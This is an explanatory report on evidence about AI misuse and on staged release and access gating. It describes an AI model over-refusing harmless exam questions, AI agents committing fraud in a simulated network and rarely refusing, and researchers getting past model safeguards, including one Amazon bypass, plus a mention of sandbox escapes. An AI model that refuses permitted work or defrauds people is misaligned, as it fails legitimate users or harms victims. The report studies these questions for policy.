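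Defensive gains are difficult to measure because an attack that never happens leaves no record. In May 2026, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day attack. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google discovered it first, which may have prevented that. Even in this favourable case, nobody can say how many victims there would have been.

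Finding a flaw protects nobody until owners of affected systems install the fix, and many are slow to do so. According to Verizon figures cited by Tenable, a security company, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a government list of flaws known to be exploited, and the median time to fix them was rising. The automated system that Google described in November exploits this delay. Attackers can learn from each update where to look, so if AI helps software makers publish many more fixes, it also gives attackers more flaws to try on systems where the fixes haven't been installed.

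Guru and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. If that is right, the benefits should appear first at organisations that install updates within hours, while schools, small companies and others that take months may suffer more attacks. Comparing losses at fast and slow organisations would test this prediction better than a national total, in which the two effects could cancel out.

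## Whether safeguards and access matter more than capability

The hackers Anthropic banned used a model trained to refuse them, on a service that could shut them out. Someone who downloads an equally capable model faces neither obstacle. If safeguards and access largely determine how much misuse occurs, a mediocre model without these protections could do more harm than a far more capable one with them. UK AISI drew roughly that conclusion from its fraud study, attributing the level of risk to safety training rather than capability.

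### What the fraud study measured

The study, described in full in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), covered romance scams, identity theft and CEO fraud, in which the offender poses as a company's boss. For each crime, the researchers wrote requests for a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organised group. Every test followed the crime from planning to expansion through 12 requests in a fixed order. Some versions stated the criminal purpose and others gave an innocent-sounding one. In total, the researchers ran 20,088 differently configured evaluations on 14 text models, repeating each five times.

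GPT-4.1 graded the answers on two six-point scales that police and policy experts had helped to design. The actionability scale measures whether an offender could use the answer as is. A refusal scores 1, general information scores 2 and ready-to-use material scores 4. Of the answers, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2, and 5.6 percent scored 4 or more. The other scale measures how far an answer goes beyond a basic web search, as judged by experts. On that scale, 67.5 percent of answers went no further than a basic search.

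Two of the models were "uncensored" open-weight models, retrained to stop refusing requests. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of their answers, four times the overall rate. For innocent-sounding requests, predicted actionability scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models in the study, to 3.26 for an uncensored Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. The choice of model affected actionability more than the wording of the request or the type of fraud did, and the offender's skill made little difference.

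According to UK AISI's summary, the most useful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The percentages in Mai and colleagues' paper don't support this for the two uncensored models, which would have had to give a quarter of all the answers in the study to supply all the ready-to-use ones. If all 14 models answered equally often, the two gave a seventh of all the answers and 57 percent of the ready-to-use ones. But Mai and colleagues ran many of the other models at several settings, and that share falls to about 26 percent if each setting is counted separately. UK AISI may be counting ordinary models with light safety training as weakened. An unmodified Mistral model had the highest predicted score for information.

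### What the sample leaves out

A fair test of capability needs strong and weak models, each with and without safeguards. This study had no strong model without safeguards. Its uncensored models have 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, and the leading models all came with their developers' safeguards. A weak model without safeguards outscored strong models with them, which is good evidence that safeguards matter, but the study can't show how much more an offender would gain from a strong model without safeguards.

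The tasks also left little room for capability to matter. A small model can write a plausible dating profile, so a better one adds little. But very few answers reached the top two grades, which required tools that carry out tasks largely by themselves. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the models, so limited capability did hold scores down at the top of the scale.

Among six reasoning models, answers that used more reasoning gave consistently more help. UK AISI's summary nevertheless lists extended reasoning among the abilities that showed no similar trend. Both can be true if developers also protect their reasoning models better, which Mai and colleagues consider possible. One model gave slightly less help with web search than without it, but the version with web search may also have had extra safeguards.

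The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the summary makes. Among 2025 models, whether a model would help with the written parts of a fraud depended more on its safeguards than on its capability. The study did not test images or voices, and its newest model came out in September 2025.

### Agents that commit the fraud themselves

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models carry out fraud themselves. Its simulated social network had 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all AI agents. The fraudsters posted bait, built trust in private messages and then asked for money. In the main tests, the model behind the fraudsters varied, while Qwen-2.5-32B always played the ordinary users.

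| Model playing the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 percent | 0 percent |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-4o | 4 percent | 11.1 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 percent | 21.1 percent |
| o4-mini | 6 percent | 44.4 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 percent | 45.8 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 percent | 76.5 percent |
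| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 percent | 60.2 percent |

Success at fraud generally rose with scores on general capability tests, but the largest Llama model often took no action, and Gemini did worse than its capability would suggest. DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more than twice as many users as Claude Sonnet 4, although Claude was more persuasive in private. DeepSeek-R1's agents wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's agents and 113 by Qwen-2.5-72B's, and they often worked together on the same victim. When Ren and colleagues blocked private coordination among the fraudsters, the share of users defrauded fell from 41 to 17 percent.

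Apart from that Llama model, the models hardly ever refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate of the rest, at 0.3 percent.

However, AI victims are a poor substitute for people, and the results depended heavily on which model played the potential victims. DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters cheated 11 percent of those played by Qwen-2.5-32B but only 1 percent of those played by DeepSeek-V3. With 100 potential victims, the difference between 2 and 6 percent could also be due to chance.

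AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experiments in which real people discussed political issues with chatbots. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones changed people's views more. Training in persuasion made an even bigger difference, and small models with that training could rival much larger ones. These findings make it more believable that capability matters in fraud, although persuading someone about politics is different from getting them to send money.

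### How both findings can be right

The expected harm from a harmful request depends on the chance that the model helps, multiplied by how much its help is worth. For example, if offenders send a model 100 requests, its safeguards stop 95, and each successful request earns $100, the offenders earn $500 in total.

| | Safeguards stop 95 of 100 | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | $500 | $10,000 |
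| Model twice as useful to offenders | $1,000 | $20,000 |

Removing the safeguards raises the proceeds twentyfold, while using the better model only doubles them. But the better model adds more when the safeguards are gone ($10,000) than when they work ($500). Mai and colleagues mostly measured the effect of safeguards, while Ren and colleagues measured how much capability adds once a model takes part.

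Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4, appear in both studies. In conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 for actionability when the request was openly criminal and 2.03 when it sounded innocent, so it mostly refused or gave general information. As an agent in the simulation, it had the highest success rate in private conversations of any model in the table. The same model can evidently have strong safeguards in a chat and weak ones as an agent. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety training built around isolated questions doesn't carry over to agents. That is plausible, although the models may also have treated the simulated network as fiction.

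### Capability and resistance to attack

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to misuse, so better models can't be assumed to be harder to misuse. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attempts to make them break their rules. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

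*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Every model failed repeatedly. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but individual cases varied widely. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not correspondingly harder to attack.

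An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. With only about 20 models, chance could easily produce a correlation that large even if there were no real link, but the true correlation could also be as high as about 0.66, which would be fairly strong. The result is therefore only weak evidence that capability makes no difference, though it is good evidence that developers can't rely on capability to protect a model.

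The figure does not measure the harm that follows a successful attack either. If a strong model and a weak one are equally easy to attack, the strong one gives the attacker more. The contest also included outsiders' attempts to mislead an agent working for someone else, which is a different problem from a user who wants help with a crime.

### Uneven protection

AISI attributes differences in protection mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing safeguards. When it tested two leading systems released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's. A novice would probably need far longer. However, AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without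 safeguards.

Biology is among the subjects with the strongest safeguards. Companies have built extra monitoring for it, and requests for help with a biological weapon are rarely innocent, so blocking them has little effect on ordinary users. The same system may be much easier to misuse for other harms. AISI found that some systems answered certain harmful requests even when no one tried to bypass the safeguards.

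A company's average refusal rate can be misleading because offenders don't choose models or subjects at random, and those who compare several services will favour the least protected one. Suppose four equally useful services stop 99 percent of requests for a particular crime and a fifth stops 20 percent. The average is 83 percent, but an offender who knows about the fifth service can use it and be stopped only 20 percent of the time.

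### How far open-weight models trail

Safeguards on closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, become much less effective once an equally good open-weight model is available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

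The estimate rests largely on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 separate hacking tasks, it performed about as well as closed models from February. On simulated networks, where a model must complete a long series of steps, it matched only a closed model from the previous November. Refusals barely hindered the tests of open-weight models. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and its closed counterpart both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 a task, compared with $15 for the closed model.

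Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a later model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability in early 2026.

The level that open models have reached matters more to a potential victim than how far they trail the strongest models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had completed 11 steps on average,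 and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Real companies are harder targets, since the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that Moonshot's newer model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", so open models had kept pace with a fast-moving frontier. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had reduced the hacking data before releasing the weights. The model may have performed well anyway because the cut was modest, or because much of its hacking ability comes from general programming skill.

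Filtering a model's training data limits what the model can do, so this safeguard can still work when users control the model. AISI found in October 2026 that filtering was effective for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities intact, but that further training might undo its effects.

Even without safeguards, a model can only provide the abilities it has. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how OpenAI trained its own open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold. The same experiment on a leading open model from late 2026 might turn out differently.

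### Misuse that moves elsewhere

An offender whom a company blocks may give up, try again or switch to another model. Let s be the share of attempts that the safeguards stop, d the share of those that move to another model, and r the success of the moved attempts relative to unblocked attempts on the original model. The misuse that remains, as a share of what would have happened without safeguards, is

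1 − s(1 − d · r).

Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts to misuse its model, half of the blocked attempts move to other models, and those are 80 percent as successful there. Misuse of the company's own model falls by 90 percent, but total misuse falls by only 54 percent. If no other model could serve the same purpose for the first six months, total misuse would fall by the full 90 percent during that time. Safeguards can therefore prevent a large share of misuse temporarily and a smaller share permanently. If every blocked offender eventually moved to an equally good model, safeguards would only delay the misuse.

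Most of the evidence that offenders move to less restricted models comes from people who track them. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that hacking groups were turning to open-weight models because of restrictions on the leading ones. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, suggested that attackers also want to avoid being watched. That motive would remain even if a company's model never refused anything. Lawfare argued earlier that year that open models were speeding up the work of expert hackers but couldn't yet run whole campaigns unaided. Kimi K3's one complete attack in July makes that limit less reassuring, at least for poorly defended networks.

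The move away from closed models is far from complete, though. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. ReliaQuest, a security company, describes forum users weighing capability, reliability, cost and control when they choose between leading models and uncensored open ones. The trade in stolen access to Claude also suggests that open models aren't perfect substitutes, since fewer criminals would steal access if a model they could download worked just as well.

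OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that offenders may use different models at different points in an operation. Someone could use a closed model for work that looks innocent and an open one for the step that the closed model refuses. Each company would then see only part of the operation, and adding up the companies' counts could count it twice.

How many offenders switch to other tools probably depends on their skill and determination. A government hacking group can run a large model on its own computers. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up after a refusal, unless a nudification app is just as easy to find. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that even guardrails that were fairly easy to bypass had some positive effect.

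Nobody has measured d or r directly, but researchers could estimate their product when a company tightens its rules. They would need to measure how much successful misuse fell on that company's service, and how much the same kind of harm fell across all services among the people its users had been targeting. In the example above, these figures would be 90 and 54 percent. Dividing 54 by 90 gives 0.6, so misuse equal to 40 percent of the apparent reduction would have moved elsewhere. Victims' reports are the best source for the second figure because victims don't need to know which model the offender used.

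## What the evidence implies for staged release and capability gating

A restriction that only sends offenders to another service still has a cost for the honest users it blocks. Anderljung and Hazell compare the two effects in their Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply the Value Ratio, which is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use, by a Targetedness Ratio:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse / average effect on a caught use)

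Anderljung and Hazell's equation for targetedness divides the percentage reduction in harm by the percentage loss of benefit, but their verbal definition inverts this ratio. They presumably meant the equation, because only it gives a better-targeted restriction a higher score. Multiplying the equation's ratio by the ratio of total harm to total benefit gives the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the benefit that it destroys. If the result is above 1, the restriction is worthwhile, before counting the cost of running it.

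### A worked example

Suppose a model brings $100 million of benefit and $20 million of harm a year, which gives a Value Ratio of 0.2. A new rule stops 60 percent of misuses and 2 percent of legitimate uses, which gives a Targetedness Ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 6, which equals the $12 million of harm the rule prevents divided by the $2 million of benefit legitimate users lose.

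Use then grows tenfold. If misuse grows with an elasticity of 0.45, as AIUC's full indices imply for AI incidents, it rises only 2.8-fold, and the Value Ratio falls to 0.056. The table's last column assumes that 40 percent of the prevented misuse moves to other services.

| Situation | Value Ratio | Tradeoff | Tradeoff if 40 percent moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.2 | 6 | 3.6 |
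| Use grows tenfold | 0.056 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Use grows tenfold and each misuse does five times the harm | 0.28 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

If misuse grows more slowly than use, the case for a fixed rule weakens over time, unless severity rises. But the rule can achieve more even as the ratio falls. In the second row, before accounting for misuse that moves elsewhere, the rule prevents about $34 million of harm at a cost of $20 million, so the net gain is about $14 million, up from $10 million at the start.

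Developers can also reduce the harm of mistakenly blocking legitimate users by giving blocked users an answer from a weaker model. If that answer is worth four-fifths as much as the stronger model's, a legitimate user loses only a fifth of what they would lose by getting no answer. However, offenders also get the weaker model's help unless it refuses them.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to limit harm or punish offenders after misuse has occurred, because by then someone knows how the offender used the model. They consider limits on capability more justified where those measures are not enough, where misuse could do great harm, or where a limit would barely affect legitimate users.

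### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI found no misuse during GPT-2's staged release in 2019, but it couldn't see what people did with the copies they downloaded. That year a Harvard student used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme, as Anderljung and Hazell recount. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where they came from. Partly in response, the US government's portal for public comments added CAPTCHAs, which are meant to block automated submissions regardless of what software wrote them.

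Later staged releases more often limited who could use a model, as with DALL-E 2's waiting list and Voice Engine's chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a small group of major technology companies, hoping that defenders could use the time to strengthen their systems (Fortune, 2026). The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

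The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the time of the update, it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

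In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious, objected that Anthropic was withholding details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Timing can explain the small number of patches, since a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and many reports were recent. His complaint about details is harder to answer. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe unpatched flaws, but outsiders can't check its totals in the meantime.

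Restricting the strongest model didn't solve the shortage of people to fix software flaws. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. By October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

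### Vetted access to hacking abilities

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that spot risky requests. The classifiers passed most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, was the same model without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The company could therefore give everyone most of the model's usefulness while restricting a few abilities.

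OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company would expand access to its restricted tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could prove their identity. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them. OpenAI considers it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

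Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In October, it introduced three levels of access in its Cyber Verification Program so that security teams could apply for the one that suited their work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The program includes Mythos 5.1, a newer version of the restricted model.

An identity check shows who a customer is, but it can't guarantee what the customer will do or who else will use the account. Criminals have used access keys stolen from paying customers to run Claude, and a vetted customer's key would be worth more to them. Vetting therefore works best together with monitoring, and OpenAI warns that it may not offer its more permissive models to customers whose activity it can't see.

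### The June 2026 export-control order

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

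Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

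If those tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new and so added almost no risk. However, the government hadn't published its order when the law and policy site Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The public account of the government's reasons comes mostly from the company the order affected.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

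A complete shutdown stops all use and all misuse, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and its score equals the Value Ratio. It is worthwhile only if the model does more harm than good, or if officials fear that it might and need time to find out. That fear could justify a short pause while officials tested the bypass, but it is a weak reason to keep a model offline once tests show that weaker models can do the same thing.

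### Why so little misuse of the strongest models appeared

Only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Gating could explain this, but so could the short time the models had been available or a failure to detect misuse.

Offenders had little opportunity to use these models. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June and then from July 1, or about 65 of the 274 days the report covers. As an illustration, if Anthropic had picked 20 cases spread evenly over the period, and Fable had a fifth of Claude's use while it was available, the same misuse rate as other models would have produced about one Fable case, with a nearly 40 percent chance of none. At most a few hundred organisations had access to the Mythos models, and Anthropic had chosen them partly because they were unlikely to attack anyone.

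Test results are better evidence for gating than the absence of misuse cases. When an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, the model complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. In a bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test, so the protection, though strong, may not have been complete.

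Anthropic is less likely than usual to have missed misuse in one respect, because it initially kept all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, which helps investigators connect suspicious requests over time. It also chose notable and novel cases, and a first serious attack with a Mythos-class model would have qualified. But investigators may still have been investigating attacks from August. When Fable flags a hacking request, it also passes the request to Opus, so Anthropic may have recorded some failed attempts to misuse Fable as misuse of Opus.

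Short exposure alone could explain the result, so the September report is only weak evidence that gating works. A report covering the following six months would be more informative because Fable would have been available throughout. Researchers could also compare attacks that use a gated model with attacks that use an equally capable open-weight model.

### How long an adaptation buffer lasts

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society can't keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long. The first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later, a model with the same ability can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. A government that tried to restrict that ability indefinitely would have to watch a growing number of people, and its efforts would become less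 effective.

Toner would instead treat the delay as an adaptation buffer and use it to prepare. For hacking, this could mean training power grid operators and building the newest models into defensive software. For biology, it could mean screening orders for dangerous materials, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of an ability, or researchers can do so by forecasting it earlier so that preparations start sooner.

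The buffer for Mythos-level hacking was short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and in June it described Mythos 5 as comparable to Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. By early December, less than eight months after the April announcement, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, though the two models may differ at other tasks, such as finding unknown flaws. The security blog rud.is (2026) argued in August that GLM 5.3 was already equally capable and freely available. Other researchers put that model six to seven months behind the leading ones, so the restriction probably still had some value then.

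Eight months is short compared with the work to be done. Anthropic estimated in May that Mythos Preview had already found nearly 3,900 real, serious flaws in open-source software. If maintainers patched 300 of them a month, four times the total they had patched by May, they would need 13 months. Users would then have to install the updates.

Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, particularly if several dangers arrive at once. New techniques could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Distillation is another threat because it lets a competitor copy abilities from a restricted model. According to WDEZ, a broadcaster, Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and linked the operators of the largest campaign to Alibaba.

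Vetted defenders can regain a lead when a new model arrives. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws, in November. But Toner thinks using the newest models to defend against older ones works only to some extent and should be one part of a wider effort. An organisation that takes a year to install updates gains little from a model that finds flaws six months early.

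### What gating costs, and the replies

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so researchers lost access to some of its most valuable abilities. In a small test by a pseudonymous user, seconds0, Fable refused to answer 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, while Opus 4.8 answered every one. The blocks therefore heavily restricted people in one field, even though they affected under 5 percent of sessions on average. Anderljung and Hazell add that society becomes less able to examine leading models' faults when developers keep academics away from them.

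Anthropic replies that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. By August it had cut biology-related interventions by about 85 percent, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). This helped patients, students and doctors most. Fable still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic has since begun admitting life scientists to Mythos 5.1 through a separate vetting programme.

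Defenders have to attack their own systems to find out whether they are secure, and a classifier can't easily tell such a test from a crime. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a compromise in which the public model may now look for flaws in source code but not write programs that exploit them. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session, and professional testers who need the blocked capabilities can apply for vetted access. This line is sensible because defenders most often need to find flaws, though attackers can still use another model to exploit the flaws they find.

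Small firms are at a further disadvantage. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large or well-known organisations, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. A small foreign company may run the same software as a Glasswing partner but have to wait for access to the tool that finds its flaws. Small firms still benefit when a large supplier repairs its product, because all of its customers can install the fix. Anthropic also began offering free scans to open-source projects in October. Neither measure helps with software that a small company has written for itself.

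Gating also makes customers dependent on decisions they can't predict. Businesses that had moved their work to Fable 5 lost access to it without warning on June 12, although they had done nothing wrong. They could switch to a weaker model, but a hospital or power company that relied on a restricted model for its defence would need to have a backup ready.

### Biological misuse, where counts can't guide policy

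Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that we can infer very little from a count of zero. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of producing an attack, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest p still reasonably compatible with zero attacks. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

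Suppose 1 million people use a model for a year and none of them attacks anyone. The true rate could still be as high as three attacks per million users a year, or 300 a year if the model had 100 million users. If each year counts as one trial, four quiet years rule out only annual probabilities above about 53 percent. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials.)

The trials aren't independent either. All users share the same model and safeguards, so a jailbreak that spreads online raises the risk of misuse across all of them at once, and a new model makes much of the earlier record irrelevant. The bound also doesn't account for severity, so it is the same for a clumsy scam as for a pandemic.

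An invented example shows how much severity matters. Suppose unrestricted biology help would bring $10 billion of extra benefit a year and an attack would do $10 trillion of harm. Blocking that help is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than one in a thousand. Nobody could find out whether it does just by waiting, because showing that the yearly chance was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

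Counting attempts has a different problem, because an analyst sometimes has to judge a person's purpose to decide whether a request was misuse. According to the radio station WDBO, one case in Anthropic's September report concerned a grant proposal for work that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that the research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus.

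Policy therefore has to be based on tests of what models can do and what obstacles attackers face. Mythos 5 was better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The task is useful in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. These results provide some reason for caution, though producing a weapon requires much more than predicting a property on a computer.

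Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment that shows both the danger of misuse and the limits of gating. Two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a six-year-old laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 in a few hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so restricting one company's model would not have stopped them. Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on the companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more.

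Fable's first biology filter blocked nearly the whole subject, so its Targetedness Ratio within biology was probably near 1. Such a filter makes sense only if the expected harm from misuse in that field is at least as large as the benefit the filter blocks. Anthropic could reasonably have believed this about virology, given how bad an attack could be. It is much harder to believe about high-school biology, where a filter that let harmless questions through could keep nearly all of the protection while blocking far less of the benefit.

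### A release rule for each view

On the proportional view, a small release will have the same misuse rate as a large one. The developer should therefore admit enough people to measure that rate, then expand as long as the Value Ratio stays acceptable, increasing its monitoring budget in proportion to use. To show that misuse occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, it needs to check about 30,000 uses and find no misuse. The first users must also resemble later ones, so a pilot with vetted security professionals is weak evidence of how the public will behave.

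A developer who holds the bottleneck view would release most improvements widely, perhaps after giving the people who repair software a short head start. It would hold back only an ability that supplies an input offenders lack. For a romance-scam gang, this might be a model that can take over from its skilled closers, while better translation would matter less. Governments and companies would put more effort into guarding the inputs offenders lack, such as custom DNA, payment accounts and trusted web addresses.

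Under the threshold view, developers should test for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company gets access, because one user can be enough to cause a disaster. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer should withhold that ability until safeguards or outside defences are ready. A low misuse rate in the first stage would not be a reason to move to the next stage.

On the safeguards view, the developer should test the safeguards together with the model and treat every loosening of them as a new release. Fable 5.1's permission to search for flaws would count as a new release, even if the model itself had not improved. For open-weight models, the developer should assume that users will remove the safeguards and judge the release by what the unprotected model adds to the models already available.

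For Mythos Preview, the proportional rule would have supported a small public trial, and the bottleneck rule a brief head start for defenders followed by wide release. The threshold and safeguards rules support Anthropic's decision to wait until it had stronger classifiers. All four rules would have stopped the public release of Grok's photo editor within days, because the misuse rate was high, the tool removed the effort that had limited this kind of abuse, it made abuse possible on a new scale, and its safeguards allowed requests that rival models refused.
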